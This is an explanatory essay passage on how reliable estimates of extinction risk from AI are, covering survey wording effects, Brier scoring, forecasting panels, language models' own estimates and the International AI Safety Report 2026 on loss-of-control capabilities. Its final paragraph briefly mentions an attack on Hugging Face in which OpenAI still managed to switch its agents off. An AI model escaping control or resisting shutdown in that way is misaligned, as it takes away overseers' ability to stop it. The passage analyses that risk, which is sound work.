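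Small changes in wording can have an even bigger effect on estimates of small probabilities. In a study that AI Impacts describes, Karger and colleagues (2023) gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got a standard question.

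AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would type 0 or 1 into a box for percentages, so it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. It also points out that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines don't give lower numbers than the rest. This is a good reason to doubt that the true median is tiny. But if an example about lightning can move people's answers from about one in twenty to less than one in a million, they don't have a precise probability in mind.

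Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to base policy on. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because they understand how asteroids move. Nobody has comparable records or understanding for extinction from AI, so estimates of that risk rest on personal judgement. Someone who is good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting something that has never happened.

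They also pointed out that scoring forecasts won't easily expose people who exaggerate small risks. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, which is almost a perfect score. She has overstated the risk a hundredfold, but it would take a huge number of similar questions to show it. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts that had been too low.

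The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can partly address this problem by asking experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and measuring their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026 it also asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article calls the panel the best attempt at such predictions. The report says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably won't, but that the chances remain worryingly high. A panellist's good record on questions about next year's AI models would be some reason to trust their views on catastrophe, but only if the same understanding of AI is useful for both.

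*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' general question. The median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is very weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much of the same human writing, including news about surveys like this one.

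AI Impacts treats its figures as rough estimates, but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the survey shows that this is false. Second, governments have to guess about the future when they decide how strictly to regulate AI, and the guesses of thousands of researchers may be better than those of whichever adviser is available.

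The first defence is convincing. The second is weaker, because a government could admit that it doesn't know the probability and choose policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. AI Impacts' figures are good evidence that many informed people don't consider the risk of catastrophe negligible, but it would be a mistake to multiply them by the world's population to calculate expected deaths. Carlsmith's estimate is no more precise, but he explained how he reached it.

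Experts can also assess the present evidence without making numerical forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published by Bengio and colleagues in February 2026, found that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. That finding covers the systems of the time, and the conclusion could be different for a much more capable system. The attack on Hugging Face five months later provided stronger evidence of some of those capabilities, but it doesn't overturn the finding, because OpenAI was still able to switch its agents off.
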